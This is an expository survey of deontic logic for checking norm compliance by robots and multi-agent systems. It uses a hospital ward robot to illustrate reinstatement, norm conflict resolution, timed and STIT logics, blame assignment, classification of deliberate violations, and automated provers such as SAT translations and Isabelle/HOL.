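An agent may violate a norm that created an exception to another norm. In an example from Parent and van der Torre, you ought not to take a child's bicycle that you find in the street. If an elderly neighbour collapses, however, you ought to take the bicycle and ride off to call for help. If you take it but do not call for help, the prohibition applies again. Under this principle, called reinstatement, O(B|A ∧ C ∧ ¬D) follows from O(B|A) and O(¬B ∧ D|A ∧ C).

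Suppose the emergency norm requires the robot to enter the ward and deliver a defibrillator. If it enters without delivering one, it breaks the emergency norm. With reinstatement, it also breaks the ward norm, since it had no good reason to be there. Without reinstatement, the checker reports only the failure to deliver.

A second form of reinstatement occurs when another norm overrides the overriding norm. Suppose the hospital decides that the robot ought to stay out of a quarantined ward even in an emergency. This new norm overrides the emergency norm, which therefore no longer suspends the ward norm. A robot that enters anyway breaks both the new norm and the ward norm. If the ward norm were not reinstated, the robot would still have the same duty to stay out, but only one violation would be reported instead of two.

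According to Parent and van der Torre, van der Torre and Tan argued that reinstatement fails for some obligations, such as those under uncertainty, but holds for prima facie obligations. The philosopher W. D. Ross introduced the notion of a prima facie obligation in 1930. Such an obligation is binding if no other morally significant feature outweighs it, and it keeps some force even when another obligation prevails. Someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to help a person in danger still had a prima facie obligation to keep the promise.

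### Are emergencies forbidden?

The same notion helps with the odd result from system E that the ward norm and the emergency norm together forbid emergencies, O(¬e|⊤). Parent and van der Torre call this pattern "forbidden conflict". It says that if two norms clash under some condition, that condition ought not to arise. The pattern gives the right answer for the guest who left her coffee machine on to have an excuse for going home, because she created the clash herself. Van der Torre and Tan accept it for prima facie obligations but reject it as a general rule. If the ward norm keeps some force during an emergency, perhaps because every entry carries a risk of infection, then even a well-handled emergency involves a loss, and it would be better if no emergency occurred. If the emergency norm cancels the ward norm completely, nothing is lost and the conclusion is unjustified.

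The result is mostly harmless for detecting violations. The basic test checks only the contents of the norms, and no norm has ¬e as its content, so the checker never reports an emergency as a violation. The result is more of a problem in a robot that treats every derived obligation as a goal. If the exception were "when a nurse calls the robot in", such a robot would have a reason to discourage nurses from calling.

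The result can also make sensible norms inconsistent. Let c mean that a nurse calls the robot in. The ward norm and O(w|c) together imply O(¬c|⊤), so if the hospital adds P(c|⊤) to permit nurses to call, the three norms contradict each other even in E. A prover would then report a conflict where the hospital had only described an ordinary exception.

### Choosing which norm prevails

Specificity resolves the conflict between the ward norm and the emergency norm, but it can't resolve a conflict in an emergency in a quarantined ward, since neither emergency nor quarantine implies the other. The hospital could write a norm for that case. If it has hundreds of norms, it will probably also want a general method for resolving such conflicts.

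*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2018), a shorter version of the survey, divides such methods into those that rank norms and those that change them. Most rank them, often by one of three principles from law: the more specific norm prevails (*lex specialis*), the more recent one (*lex posterior*), or the one from the higher authority (*lex superior*). If the infection-control office outranks the department that wrote the emergency norm, the robot ought to stay out. If recency decides, the answer depends on which norm the hospital issued last. The survey concludes that no single method is best for all systems.

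A ranking of individual norms does not always determine which set of norms to keep. In an example from Parent and van der Torre, a duty with priority 3 requires both p and q, a duty with priority 2 requires not-p, and a duty with priority 1 requires not-q. An agent can keep either the first duty or the other two. If the highest-priority duty always comes first, the agent should do p and q. If the agent should keep as many duties as possible, it should do neither. If the priorities are added up, the two options tie at 3. Logic programs can express such weights as weak constraints, but someone still has to choose how to combine them.

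Kollingbaum and colleagues change the norms instead. Their method, curtailment, narrows one norm until it no longer overlaps with the other. In their example, one norm forbids agents to move block a, and another permits them to move it from block r. Adding the constraint "not from r" to the prohibition removes the conflict. The hospital could similarly change the emergency norm to O(w|e ∧ ¬q), or the quarantine norm to O(¬w|q ∧ ¬e). The method computes the new constraint but does not specify which norm to narrow.

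### Letting the later norm win

Repeated edits to norms become hard to manage as the norms change. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) avoids these edits by keeping every norm as originally stated, together with the time of the statement. The calculus then derives what is obligatory, impermissible or optional using default rules, which allow a conclusion unless something known contradicts it. A later statement can block a conclusion from an earlier one, so nobody has to rewrite the earlier norm.

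Obligations extend to more general actions, so an agent that must help cook must also help, because helping cook is a kind of helping. Prohibitions extend to more specific actions, so an agent that must not cook must not cook vegetables. Both obligations and prohibitions extend to more specific contexts.

Olson and colleagues prove from these rules that the later norm wins whenever two norms really contradict each other. They also call the preference for specific norms a red herring. If you must cook but must not cook vegetables, the more specific prohibition holds regardless of which norm came first. It doesn't override the obligation, though, because you can obey both norms by cooking something else. The sensor example is similar, since one can place the sensor outside the forbidden area.

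When two norms really contradict each other, the outcome depends on their order. If "you cannot cook vegetables" comes before "you must help cook vegetables", the obligation creates an exception to the prohibition. In the reverse order, the prohibition cancels the obligation entirely.

This makes sense for a person who changes their mind, the case the calculus is designed for, but it is riskier for a rulebook. Suppose the hospital issues the ward norm in January and the emergency norm in March. The calculus correctly treats the emergency norm as an exception. But if the hospital reissues the ward norm in June, perhaps only to correct a spelling mistake, the ward norm becomes the later one and the robot ought to stay out even in an emergency. The argument against specificity concerns specific actions and does not show that a norm for a specific context should lose to a newer general one. Olson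 and colleagues point out that Horty, whose work on default logic inspired theirs, was more concerned with legal theory and treated norms as an unordered set. That seems the better starting point for the hospital's norms.

### Colouring a graph of conflicts

Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, a master's dissertation that appeared online in 2025, separates the search for a compatible set of norms from the policy for choosing between them. The method starts from a graph in which each norm is a point and a line joins any two norms that conflict. The basic version then has three steps:

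1. Colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour.
2. Score each colour by a chosen policy, such as recency, authority, specificity or simply the number of norms.
3. Keep the norms of the best colour and drop the rest.

No two norms of the same colour conflict, so the robot can follow all the norms that remain. Joyce also proves that these norms form an admissible set, which in argumentation theory means that they do not attack each other and that, whenever an outside norm attacks one of them, one of them attacks it back. Because Joyce treats every conflict as a mutual attack, each norm defends itself, so the proof guarantees only that the remaining norms do not conflict.

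The basic version can drop a norm because of its colour, even if the norm conflicts with nothing. A second version restores every norm compatible with those already chosen. The most developed versions keep all the norms but curtail those with lower-ranked colours, so that the robot ignores a curtailed norm whenever a conflicting higher-ranked norm applies and can be followed.

Joyce tested the two versions without curtailment on sets of 16 norms with randomly placed conflicts. Both kept more norms than a method that dropped conflicting norms at random, but fewer than an earlier method by Oren and colleagues that looks for a largest admissible set. Joyce then scored the remaining norms by how often they outranked the norms they had displaced, running 250 trials for each number of conflicts. Restoring the compatible norms did not change this score.

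The robot example can test whether the method keeps the right norms, which random conflicts cannot show. The emergency norm conflicts with both the ward norm and the quarantine norm, which do not conflict with each other. Two colours are enough, one for the emergency norm and one for the other two. If the policy is to keep as many norms as possible, the method keeps the ward and quarantine norms. The robot would then never answer an emergency, even with curtailment, because the ward norm applies at all times and the robot can always follow it by staying out.

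If the policy ranks more specific norms higher, the emergency norm takes precedence over the ward norm. The method then curtails both the ward norm and the quarantine norm, so the robot ought to enter a quarantined ward in an emergency. But specificity does not rank the emergency norm above the quarantine norm, which is curtailed only because it has the same colour as the ward norm. A designer who uses the method should therefore check, for each conflict it resolves, whether the policy ranks the two norms involved.

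## Deadlines, sequences of actions and several agents

Suppose the robot enters the ward at noon and three seconds later has not announced itself. A checker that has only the sentences w and a cannot yet tell whether the robot has broken the announcement norm. The ranking puts a silent entry below an announced one, but both are still possible, and the ranking does not specify how long the robot may wait. If the hospital sets a limit of ten seconds, the robot violates the norm if it is still silent ten seconds after noon. Without a limit, it could put off the announcement forever. Pigozzi and van der Torre use the example of someone who keeps postponing a visit to a relative to argue that every obligation to act should have a deadline.

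A ranking of situations also leaves out who did what. It gives the same grade to a situation whether a porter pushed the robot into the ward or the robot drove in itself. It can also rank sunshine above rain, even though nobody has a duty to make the sun shine. A designer could add a separate propositional letter for every agent and every second, but the specification would soon become unmanageable. The logics below build times, actions or agents into the norms.

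### Norms with clocks

Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider (2021), in *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic*, attach intervals of whole time steps to obligations (O), prohibitions (F) and permissions (P). A step can be a second, a day or any other unit. The simplest norms have one action and one interval:

- O[3,5](a): the agent ought to do a at least once between steps 3 and 5.
- F[3,5](a): the agent ought not to do a at any of those steps.
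- P[3,5](a): the agent may do a during those steps.

A conditional norm adds a triggering action by the agent or its environment. O[I](a |[R] b) means that if b happens during the interval I, the agent ought to do a within the interval R, counted from b. If I is omitted, the norm applies at all times. The condition here sets the time from which the deadline is counted, whereas in a preference model it limits which situations are compared. The robot's announcement norm becomes O(announce |[1,10] enter), so a robot that enters at second 100 ought to announce itself between seconds 101 and 110.

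Three operators also combine norms into larger ones. A sequence requires the agent to fulfil one norm and then another. A preference pairs a norm with a fallback that applies if the agent violates the first. The second norm's interval starts when the agent fulfils the first norm in a sequence, or violates it in a preference. The third operator offers a choice between two norms.

The checker compares the norms with a trace, a time-stamped list of actions such as (enter, 100)(announce, 104), and gives two verdicts. The duty verdict is positive if the agent met its obligations and obeyed its prohibitions, and permissions never affect it. The right verdict is positive if the agent used a permission within its interval. An agent that does a permitted action too late therefore gets a negative right verdict but breaks no duty. A designer who wants to forbid the late action has to add a prohibition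 that covers the time outside the interval.

A further function returns the moment of violation:

- For an obligation, it is the last step of the interval.
- For a prohibition, it is the first step at which the agent does the forbidden action.
- For a conditional obligation, it is the time of the trigger plus the last step of the reaction interval.
- A permission has no moment of violation.

If the robot enters at second 100 and stays silent, the function returns 110. It also returns 110 if the robot announces itself at second 115, because a late announcement does not undo the violation.

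### The missed delivery

The paper's main example is an online delivery service with three norms. Customers ought to collect their goods at home when the delivery arrives, between three and five days after the order. If they miss the delivery, the post agent leaves a notice, and they ought to collect the goods from the post station within seven days of the notice. They may return the goods within 30 days of collecting them. In the logic, the first norm is O[3,5](collect at home), its fallback is O(collect |[0,7] notice), and the sequence ends with P[0,30](return).

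| Trace | Duty verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Collected at home on day 3, returned on day 31 | Kept | Used |
| Notice on day 5, collected on day 18 | Violated on day 12 | Not used |
| Collected at home on day 3, returned on day 37 | Kept | Not used in time |

The checker calculates the violation on day 12 as follows:

1. The customer does not collect the goods at home by day 5, so the first norm is violated on day 5.
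2. The fallback starts on day 5, and the notice arrives the same day.
3. The customer has seven days from the notice, and 5 + 7 = 12.
4. The trace shows no collection by day 12, so the customer has violated the fallback and therefore the combined norm.

A monitor can report this on day 12 without waiting to see whether the customer ever comes. If the customer had collected the goods on day 10, the combined norm would count as kept, and the verdict would not show the missed home delivery. Kharraz and colleagues suggest adding an index to record whether the agent complied in the best or second-best way. The hospital would need this index if it made the announcement norm a fallback for the ward norm, because an announced entry would otherwise get the same verdict as staying out.

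The example also shows how one party's omission can help another. If the post agent never leaves a notice, nothing triggers the fallback, so by the definitions a customer who collects nothing has kept the combined norm. Read literally, the definitions give the same result if the notice arrives on day 4, because the fallback only covers notices from day 5 onwards.

Kharraz and colleagues left negation and conjunction out of the logic to avoid known problems of deontic logic. The logic allows only one action per time step, so the robot cannot enter and announce itself at the same instant. A conditional obligation applies only to the first occurrence of its trigger, so a robot that enters the ward five times in a shift would comply by announcing the first entry. *On the Specification and Monitoring of Timed Normative Systems* (Azzopardi, Pace and Schapachnik, 2021) lists duration, discharge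 and attempted actions among the choices that designers of timed formalisms have to make.

### Conflicts over intervals

Kharraz and colleagues call two norms contradicting if no trace fulfils the duties of both. The obligation O[3,5](a) and the prohibition F[2,6](a) are contradicting, because the agent would break the prohibition at every step at which it could fulfil the obligation. They call two norms conflicting if in some situation the agent cannot use a right without breaking another norm. The permission P[3,5](a) and the prohibition F[4,5](a) conflict at steps 4 and 5, but the agent can still use its permission at step 3.

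Neither definition covers the clash between the ward norm and the emergency norm. Suppose the robot must never enter, F(enter), but ought to enter within 60 seconds of an alarm, O(enter |[0,60] alarm). The norms are not contradicting, because a trace with no alarm fulfils both, and they are not conflicting, because neither is a permission. But once the alarm goes off, the robot has to break one of them. A useful test would assume the alarm has gone off and check whether the robot can still comply with both norms.

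The 2021 paper left an algorithm for finding contradictions and conflicts to an extended version. *On Conflicts and Satisfiability in Metric Timed Normative Logics* (Kharraz, Schneider and Leucker, 2024), a partial sequel, presents a working checker for a different and mostly simpler language, which has conjunction and negation but no permissions, conditional norms, sequences or fallbacks. The checker uses Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, to look for a trace that complies with all the norms. It only has to consider traces with no more actions than there are obligations. The problem is NP-complete, so a program can check a proposed trace quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

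The sequel distinguishes total conflicts, which no trace can avoid, from partial ones. The conflict between O[0,9](a) and F[6,9](a) is partial because the agent can comply with both by performing a before step 6. The paper proposes resolving such a conflict by shortening the obligation to O[0,5](a), so that it no longer overlaps with the prohibition. A conflict can also arise when the agent must perform more actions than there are time steps. The paper defines this kind only for obligations with the same interval, which seems too narrow. If one delivery is due at step 1 and two others are due at step 1 or 2, the robot cannot make all three, although only two of them share an interval. The solver would find no compliant trace, but the case appears to be an exception to the paper's lemma that every such failure involves one of its two kinds of conflict.

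*Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (Azzopardi and Pace, 2024) covers several parties, permissions and continuous time. It uses an automaton with clocks, a formalism introduced by Chircop, Pace and Schneider in *An Automata-Based Formalism for Normative Documents with Real-Time*. Each state has norms attached. Some norms lapse when the automaton leaves the state; a duty to keep quiet in the ward might be one. Others persist, such as a duty to be disinfected within an hour of a visit. Persistent norms are the main difficulty because they can conflict with norms from a much later state. The method therefore rewrites them as norms of each state in which they are still active, which can make the automaton exponentially larger.

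Azzopardi and Pace count opposing norms as a conflict whenever both are in force at the same moment. An obligation to act between times 0 and 10 therefore conflicts with a prohibition on the same act between times 0 and 5, even though the agent can comply with both by waiting until time 6. This gives a designer more warnings, including some about norms that an agent could easily follow. The algorithm is sound but not complete, and making it complete would require even more computation.

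### May an agent assume that others comply?

Chisholm's puzzle has a two-agent version in which the robot ought to stay out of the ward, and the hospital technician ought to take it out of service if it enters and leave it in service otherwise. If the robot enters, the technician ought to take it out of service, by factual detachment. But by deontic detachment, the technician ought to leave it in service, because the robot ought to stay out. Pigozzi and van der Torre note that giving the duties separate times or agents makes the paradox disappear "in a way", although the versions in which the duties share a time and an agent remain.

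The two-agent version also reveals the questionable assumption that the technician may treat the robot's duty as already fulfilled. David Makinson discussed this assumption using an example he attributed to Sven Ove Hansson. John owes Peter $1000 and ought to pay him. If John pays, Peter ought to give him a receipt, but Peter has no duty to do so until John has paid.

The same chain of reasoning seems fine when one agent has all the duties. Suppose an author's text area measures 25 by 15 cm, which requires a 12-point font for the main text, which in turn requires a 10-point font for the references. The author can conclude at once that the references ought to be in 10-point type. Makinson's principle is that agents may assume that they themselves will comply, but not that others will. Timing also matters, because a duty to do something eventually supports the next step less well than a duty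 to do it now.

Pigozzi and van der Torre turn this principle into a procedure. Each norm's content must be under the control of a single agent. For each agent, the procedure then does the following:

1. Select the norms whose content the agent controls, leaving out any whose content the facts already make impossible.
2. Put a norm's content into force if its condition follows from the facts.
3. Add the agent's own obligations to the facts, and repeat until nothing new follows.

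The final set combines the results for all agents. If the only fact is the debt, John ought to pay and Peter has no duty. Once John has paid, Peter ought to write a receipt. If another norm requires Peter to file a copy when John has paid and Peter has written a receipt, the procedure derives that duty too, because the payment is a fact and the receipt is Peter's own responsibility.

The procedure derives no duty for the technician until the log shows whether the robot entered, which removes the contradiction. But its first step also discards the ward norm once the robot is inside, so a checker has to record the robot's violation separately. This makes the procedure suited to working out what agents should do next.

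### Obligations on choices

Dividing propositions among agents is a crude model of action, since an outcome often depends on what several agents do. STIT ("see to it that") logics represent this more precisely. At any moment, each agent's choices divide the possible situations into groups. An agent sees to it that A if A is true throughout the group it has chosen. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) describes a central principle of these logics, the independence of agents, under which every combination of the agents' available choices is possible.

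Obligations in STIT logic concern choices. In John Horty's semantics, an agent ought to see to it that A if all its best choices guarantee A. Horty's gambling example shows why ranking situations is not enough to determine what an agent ought to do. A man with five dollars can keep them, or he can gamble and end up with ten dollars or nothing. The best situation is the one in which he gambles and wins, so a ranking of situations implies that he ought to gamble, even though the odds are unknown.

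Horty instead ranks one choice above another if every possible outcome of the first is at least as good as every possible outcome of the second, and the reverse is not true. Gambling and refraining are then incomparable, so the man has no duty either way. A hospital robot might have to choose between a lift that is fast unless someone is using it and a ramp that always takes a moderate time. A checker should not report a violation just because the robot took the ramp and the lift turned out to be free. The odds can also matter if they are known. In the logic of *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026), an agent ought to take the action with the highest expected value, which depends on how desirable and how likely its outcomes are.

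Other agents' choices can have the same effect as chance. In another of Horty's examples, two drivers approach each other on a one-lane road and cannot communicate. They avoid a collision only if exactly one of them swerves. Beforehand, neither choice is better, so neither driver has a duty to swerve. If both stay on the road and crash, then in retrospect each ought to have swerved, given what the other did. A checker that used this retrospective "ought" would find two violations after every collision, although neither driver could have known what to do. Horty holds that a driver may regret the choice but does not deserve blame for it.

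A related problem is whether an agent's obligations now depend on what it will choose later. Professor Procrastinate has been invited to review a book. Accepting and writing the review is best, declining is second best, and accepting without writing it is worst. The professor could write the review but would not. Possibilists hold that the professor ought to accept, because that is the first step of the best available plan. Actualists hold that the professor ought to decline, because accepting would lead to the worst outcome. A checker must choose between these views when a robot that often abandons deliveries halfway accepts another one. On the possibilist view, the robot was right to accept, because it could complete the delivery. On the actualist view, it should have left the delivery to someone else, because it will probably abandon this one too.

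Lyon and van Berkel show how a program can check compliance in a STIT logic. Yara has promised to return a hammer to Kai before noon, and she can walk or drive. Walking would get her there on time, but this does not make walking obligatory, because driving might also get her there on time. If walking were the only way to arrive by noon, she would be obliged to walk. To check whether driving complies, the program searches for a proof that she ought not to drive. It finds none, so driving is compatible with her duties.

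The program cannot detect violations by testing whether an action is consistent with the norms, because someone can consistently have a duty to drive on the left and still drive on the right. A consistency test can instead check whether an agent can fulfil all its duties together. If Yara has also promised to collect a package and cannot do both before noon, the two duties and this fact are inconsistent. The logic cannot yet replace the dyadic account of duties after a violation because it has no conditional obligations, which Lyon and van Berkel leave to future work.

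Rong and Ding (2025) add the operators "next" and "until" in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*. With these operators, one can state that a borrower ought to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid. Each agent's duties at a given moment are fixed before anyone acts, but an action can change the duties at the next moment. The robot's entry therefore cannot change what the technician ought to do at that moment, but it can give the technician a duty at the next one. Rong and Ding prove that the logic is decidable, so a program can in principle determine whether any given formula is valid.

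### Blame between two parties

Even if the checker knows what each agent did, it may be unclear which one caused a violation. Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, examine this for two parties that act at the same time steps. The record contains what each party attempted or enabled, and an action succeeds only if both enable it. The rules for norms addressed to one party are as follows:

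| Norm for party 1 | When it is violated | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to do a | At least one party does not enable a | Party 1 if it did not try, otherwise party 2 |
| Prohibition on a | Both parties enable a | Party 1 |
| Permission to do a | Party 1 tries a and party 2 does not enable it | Party 2 |

In the paper's example, two factory robots have to lift packages together, and a failed lift gives them one more chance. If the first robot detects a package and tries to lift it twice, both times without help from the second robot, the norm is violated at the second failure and the second robot gets the blame. If the first robot had not tried again, it would get the blame instead, even though the second robot did not help either time. This rule for assigning blame assumes that a party has no duty to cooperate if the party with the main duty does not try.

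These rules would be useful if the hospital's ward door had its own controller. If the robot ought to enter in an emergency and tries to, but the controller keeps the door locked, the rules assign the blame to the controller. A log that records only successful entries could not support this conclusion, because it would look the same if the robot had never tried.

If a contract both requires and forbids a party to do something, every possible step leads to a violation, and neither party is to blame under the logic. Both parties can also be to blame at once, for violating different norms. Kharraz and colleagues define two norms as conflicting, given what has happened so far, if neither their joint fulfilment nor their violation is settled yet but every possible next step violates at least one of them. If the emergency norm required the robot to enter at the step after an alarm, its clash with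 the ward norm would count as a conflict under this definition, but not under the definitions in the timed dyadic logic.

The logic also gives each party a mistake score, which counts the violations it caused, including those that were later repaired. If one factory robot misses the first lift and both succeed on the second attempt, the contract is fulfilled, but the robot that missed has a score of one. The score can therefore distinguish a flawless run from a repaired one. It does not account for intention or moral responsibility.

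To check the parties in advance, the method models each party as a finite-state machine and the contract as an automaton, then combines them and searches for a reachable state in which the contract is violated. The running time is quadratic in the size of the contract automaton. That automaton can be exponentially larger than the written contract if the norms depend on patterns of past actions; otherwise, its size grows linearly with the contract. The method covers violations and blame, but analysis of the mistake scores is left for future work.

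### Deliberate violations

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent's reason for breaking a norm should affect how an institution responds. They define disobedience as intentional norm violation and distinguish four types of it from unintentional violations.

| Type | Example | What the agent offers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | No valid justification | Sanction, and an audit of the monitoring |
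| Norm exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | A justification | Record the breach, but waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that teach breast self-examination | An explanation of why the rule should change | Sanction, and a record for reviewing the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds so that its owner can show off an indifference to fines | Nothing | Sanction, with no influence on reform of the rule |
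| Unintentional violation | An agent does not know that a norm applies | An excuse | Usually a milder response, and clearer information |

A verdict that reports only that a violation occurred would be the same for all five. If the hospital punished every violation alike, it would penalize a robot for a justified rescue and miss evidence that a norm is badly written or unknown to the agents.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose handling violations in three stages. A monitor first determines which norms were in force and which of them the agent broke. A classifier then assigns each violation a type based on the agent's stated reasons, the evidence and whether the agent made the violation public. Finally, the institution responds according to the type. The norms are separate from the enforcement policy, so waiving a sanction does not erase the violation or change the norm.

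Their "norm exception" differs from an exception written into the norms. If the emergency norm overrides the ward norm, a robot that enters the ward to answer an alarm has violated nothing, and the monitor reports compliance. If the robot enters because it hears a patient fall, and no alarm has gone off, it has violated the ward norm, because the norms contain no exception for this case. The hospital then has to decide whether the robot's reason justifies the violation.

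The classification depends heavily on what the agent reports about itself. At a minimum, a justification has to be relevant, fit the agent's account of events and not contradict reliable evidence. An agent that invents a fall in a room without sensors could meet all these conditions. Slavkovik and colleagues did not build or test a system, and they assume that the institution makes no mistakes. They do not provide a procedure for agents to contest a verdict, which they leave to future work.

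## Automated provers and the cost of checking

An institution can classify a violation only after a monitor has determined which norms were in force, and a robot that checks its own plans has to determine this before each action. How long that takes depends on which of three questions the program has to answer:

- **Entailment:** does a given obligation follow from the norms?
- **Consistency:** can all the norms be true together?
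- **Compliance:** given a ranking of situations, did the robot do what was obligatory in its context?

Checking compliance takes the least computation, because the program only runs the basic test for violations on a ranking it already has. If the ranking is a list of comparisons between pairs, the robot's eight situations require at most 64 comparisons. If the situations have numbered grades, the program needs only one pass through the list. But every additional basic sentence doubles the number of situations, so twenty sentences give about a million and forty give about a trillion, which is too many to list.

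Checking entailment and consistency is harder because the program is given only the norms and must consider every possible ranking. One procedure can answer both questions, since the norms imply an obligation exactly when adding its negation makes them inconsistent.

### Co-NP-completeness

To find out whether some norms imply an obligation, a prover checks whether the formula "if all these norms hold, so does the obligation" is a theorem. A yes-or-no problem like this is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Here the certificate is a countermodel, a preference model in which the formula is false. A problem in co-NP is co-NP-complete if it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. The best-known example is deciding whether a formula of ordinary propositional logic is a tautology. No known method solves co-NP-complete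 problems quickly in every case, although many practical cases are easy.

Rozplokhas proved in 2024 that theoremhood is co-NP-complete in E, F, F+CM and G. It cannot be easier, because all four systems contain propositional logic, where theoremhood is already co-NP-complete. Adding conditional obligations therefore does not move the problem into a harder class. Earlier work had reached the same bound for E, F+CM and G. The question was open for F, where the best previous result allowed for certificates that grow exponentially with the formula. A method that Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern published in 1994 did not help with F, because it relied on smooth and transitive rankings, which F does not require.

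### Countermodels with few situations

The proof works by rebuilding any countermodel, however large, from a small selection of its situations. Suppose a designer asks whether the ward, announcement, emergency and drawer norms imply that the drawer ought to be locked in an emergency. With four basic sentences there are sixteen kinds of situation, but two are enough to show that the answer is no:

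| Situation | Emergency? | What the robot does | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (better) | No | Stays out | Locked |
| 2 (worse) | Yes | Enters and announces itself | Unlocked |

All four norms are true in this model, yet the drawer is unlocked in the only emergency. The ranking is transitive and total, so the model is a countermodel in all four systems.

For the general case, Rozplokhas selects situations in three steps:

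1. For each obligation that is false in the original model, keep one situation that makes it false. This is a best situation for the obligation's condition in which its content fails.
2. For each situation kept, look at every condition in the formula. If a better situation meets that condition, keep one such situation too. Otherwise, the first situation might now count as best when it did not before.
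3. Add a shared group of situations that does the same for those kept in step 2.

In E, the shared group can be three copies of one set of situations arranged in a circle, with each copy better than the one before. No situation in the circle is best under any condition in the formula, so none can make a true obligation false. F does not allow this, because some condition would have no best situation. Rozplokhas therefore replaces the circle with a chain. The top of the chain is a best situation among those that meet at least one condition in the formula. Each later situation is a best one among those that meet at least one of the remaining conditions, and the chain ends when none of the conditions left can be met. F guarantees that a best situation exists at each step. F+CM and G use similar chains. In all four systems, the number of situations grows at most with the square of the formula's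 length.

This limit also makes it possible to use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a propositional formula. Rozplokhas's translation fixes the number of situations. Its main variables record whether situation i is at least as good as situation j and whether a given part of the formula is true in situation i. Further constraints express the truth conditions. For example, O(B|A) is true if, for every situation, A is false there, B is true there, or A is true in some strictly better situation.

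If the solver finds suitable values, they describe a countermodel, and if it proves that no such values exist, the formula is a theorem. Transitivity requires a constraint for every triple of situations, so a hundred situations produce a million constraints. SAT solvers can often solve formulas of that size, but Rozplokhas published the translation without an implementation or timings.

### Proofs and countermodels from one search

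When a SAT solver shows that no countermodel exists, a designer learns little about which norms are responsible. *Dyadic obligations*, by Agata Ciabattoni, Nicola Olivetti and Xavier Parent, presents a method for E that produces either a step-by-step proof or a countermodel.

The method uses sequents. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that if all the formulas in Γ are true, then at least one formula in Δ is true. A hypersequent is a row of several sequents. During a search, each sequent works as a partial description of one situation, with the formulas on the left true and those on the right false. The program assumes that the formula it wants to prove is false and breaks it into smaller parts. Obligations have two main rules:

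- To make O(B|A) false, the program adds a situation in which A is true and B is false, and requires A to be false in every better situation.
- To make O(B|A) true, it considers three cases for each situation: A is false there, B is true there, or A is true in some better situation.

If every case ends with the same formula on both sides of a sequent, the assumption was impossible and the program has a proof. If the program reaches a case where no rule adds anything new, it can stop because the sequents in that case describe a countermodel. The search always ends because it needs only parts of the original formula.

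The gentle murderer puzzle is an example of a failed proof search. Without the norm against killing, the puzzle's other statements might seem to imply that Smith must kill. The search for a proof of this ends with two situations, one with a gentle killing and one with no killing, neither better than the other. Because the situation with no killing is among the best, Smith has no unconditional duty to kill.

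A countermodel of this kind can show why something is not obligatory. In the drawer example, the designer sees an emergency with an unlocked drawer and can tell which norm is missing. A successful proof search shows which norms the proof used.

The method is difficult to extend to stronger systems. Rozplokhas reports that the corresponding calculus for F is more complicated and provides no way to construct countermodels. *Dyadic obligations* includes no timings for E, and in 2024 Parent and Benzmüller still called its method a promising basis for a prover.

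### LogiKEy and Isabelle/HOL

Writing a separate prover for every deontic logic takes a lot of work. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents a framework, LogiKEy, that uses existing provers instead. It translates deontic logics into higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals.

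In the translation, each sentence becomes a property of situations. O(B|A) becomes the statement that, for every situation x, if A is true in x and x is at least as good as every situation where A is true, then B is true in x. This is the optimal reading of "best", and the maximal reading needs only a small change. The definition of E takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. A separate theorem guarantees that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

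Two tools in Isabelle do most of the checking. Sledgehammer sends a problem to several external provers, and Nitpick searches for finite models. Parent and Benzmüller used them to check how the properties of a ranking relate to the axioms. On the maximal reading, Sledgehammer proved that the ranking conditions for F, F+CM and G validate those systems' characteristic axioms (for G, in an equivalent form). Nitpick found counterexamples to the converses. In one, an instance of cautious monotony holds even though the ranking contains a cycle of strict betterness. A designer mostly needs the direction that Sledgehammer proved, since it allows them to check that a ranking meets the condition and then rely on the axiom.

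Isabelle solved the 82 problems in this file in 1 minute 50 seconds on an Apple M1 computer with 8 GB of memory. Nitpick took 15 seconds to find 40 models, while Sledgehammer took 1 minute 35 seconds to prove 40 results. Nitpick also gave better explanations, since it displayed each model in full, whereas Sledgehammer listed the facts used in a proof but not the steps.

The legal example in LogiKEy concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law. It has the same structure as the ward and announcement norms:

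- Personal data ought to be processed lawfully.
- If someone has processed the data unlawfully, the data ought to be erased.
- If the processing was lawful, the data ought to be kept. This norm comes from an agreement with the customer, not from the regulation.
- A company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic, Isabelle proved a contradiction from these statements within a few milliseconds. It also derived an obligation to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. In E, Nitpick found a model in which all the statements are true, which shows that they are consistent, and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary. The provers also searched for a contradiction in E and ran out of time, but a timeout alone does not prove consistency.

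This example tests consistency more than compliance. Because E lacks factual detachment, a checker still has to add the unlawful processing to the context before it can derive that Peter's data ought to be erased.

Higher-order logic lets a norm cover all data and all people, whereas a propositional prover needs a separate copy of the norm for each. But higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can answer every question about it. Benzmüller and colleagues mention a student's attempt to embed a temporal STIT logic. Nitpick's model search was of no use there because the logic requires infinite models and Nitpick searches only finite ones.

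David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller applied the framework to a much larger theory, Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. They repaired some minor problems that the provers exposed in the argument, and their version uses an extension of Carmo and Jones's logic. Isabelle therefore verifies that the conclusion follows in that logic, but not that the logic's conditions on obligations are acceptable.

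### Norms as penalties

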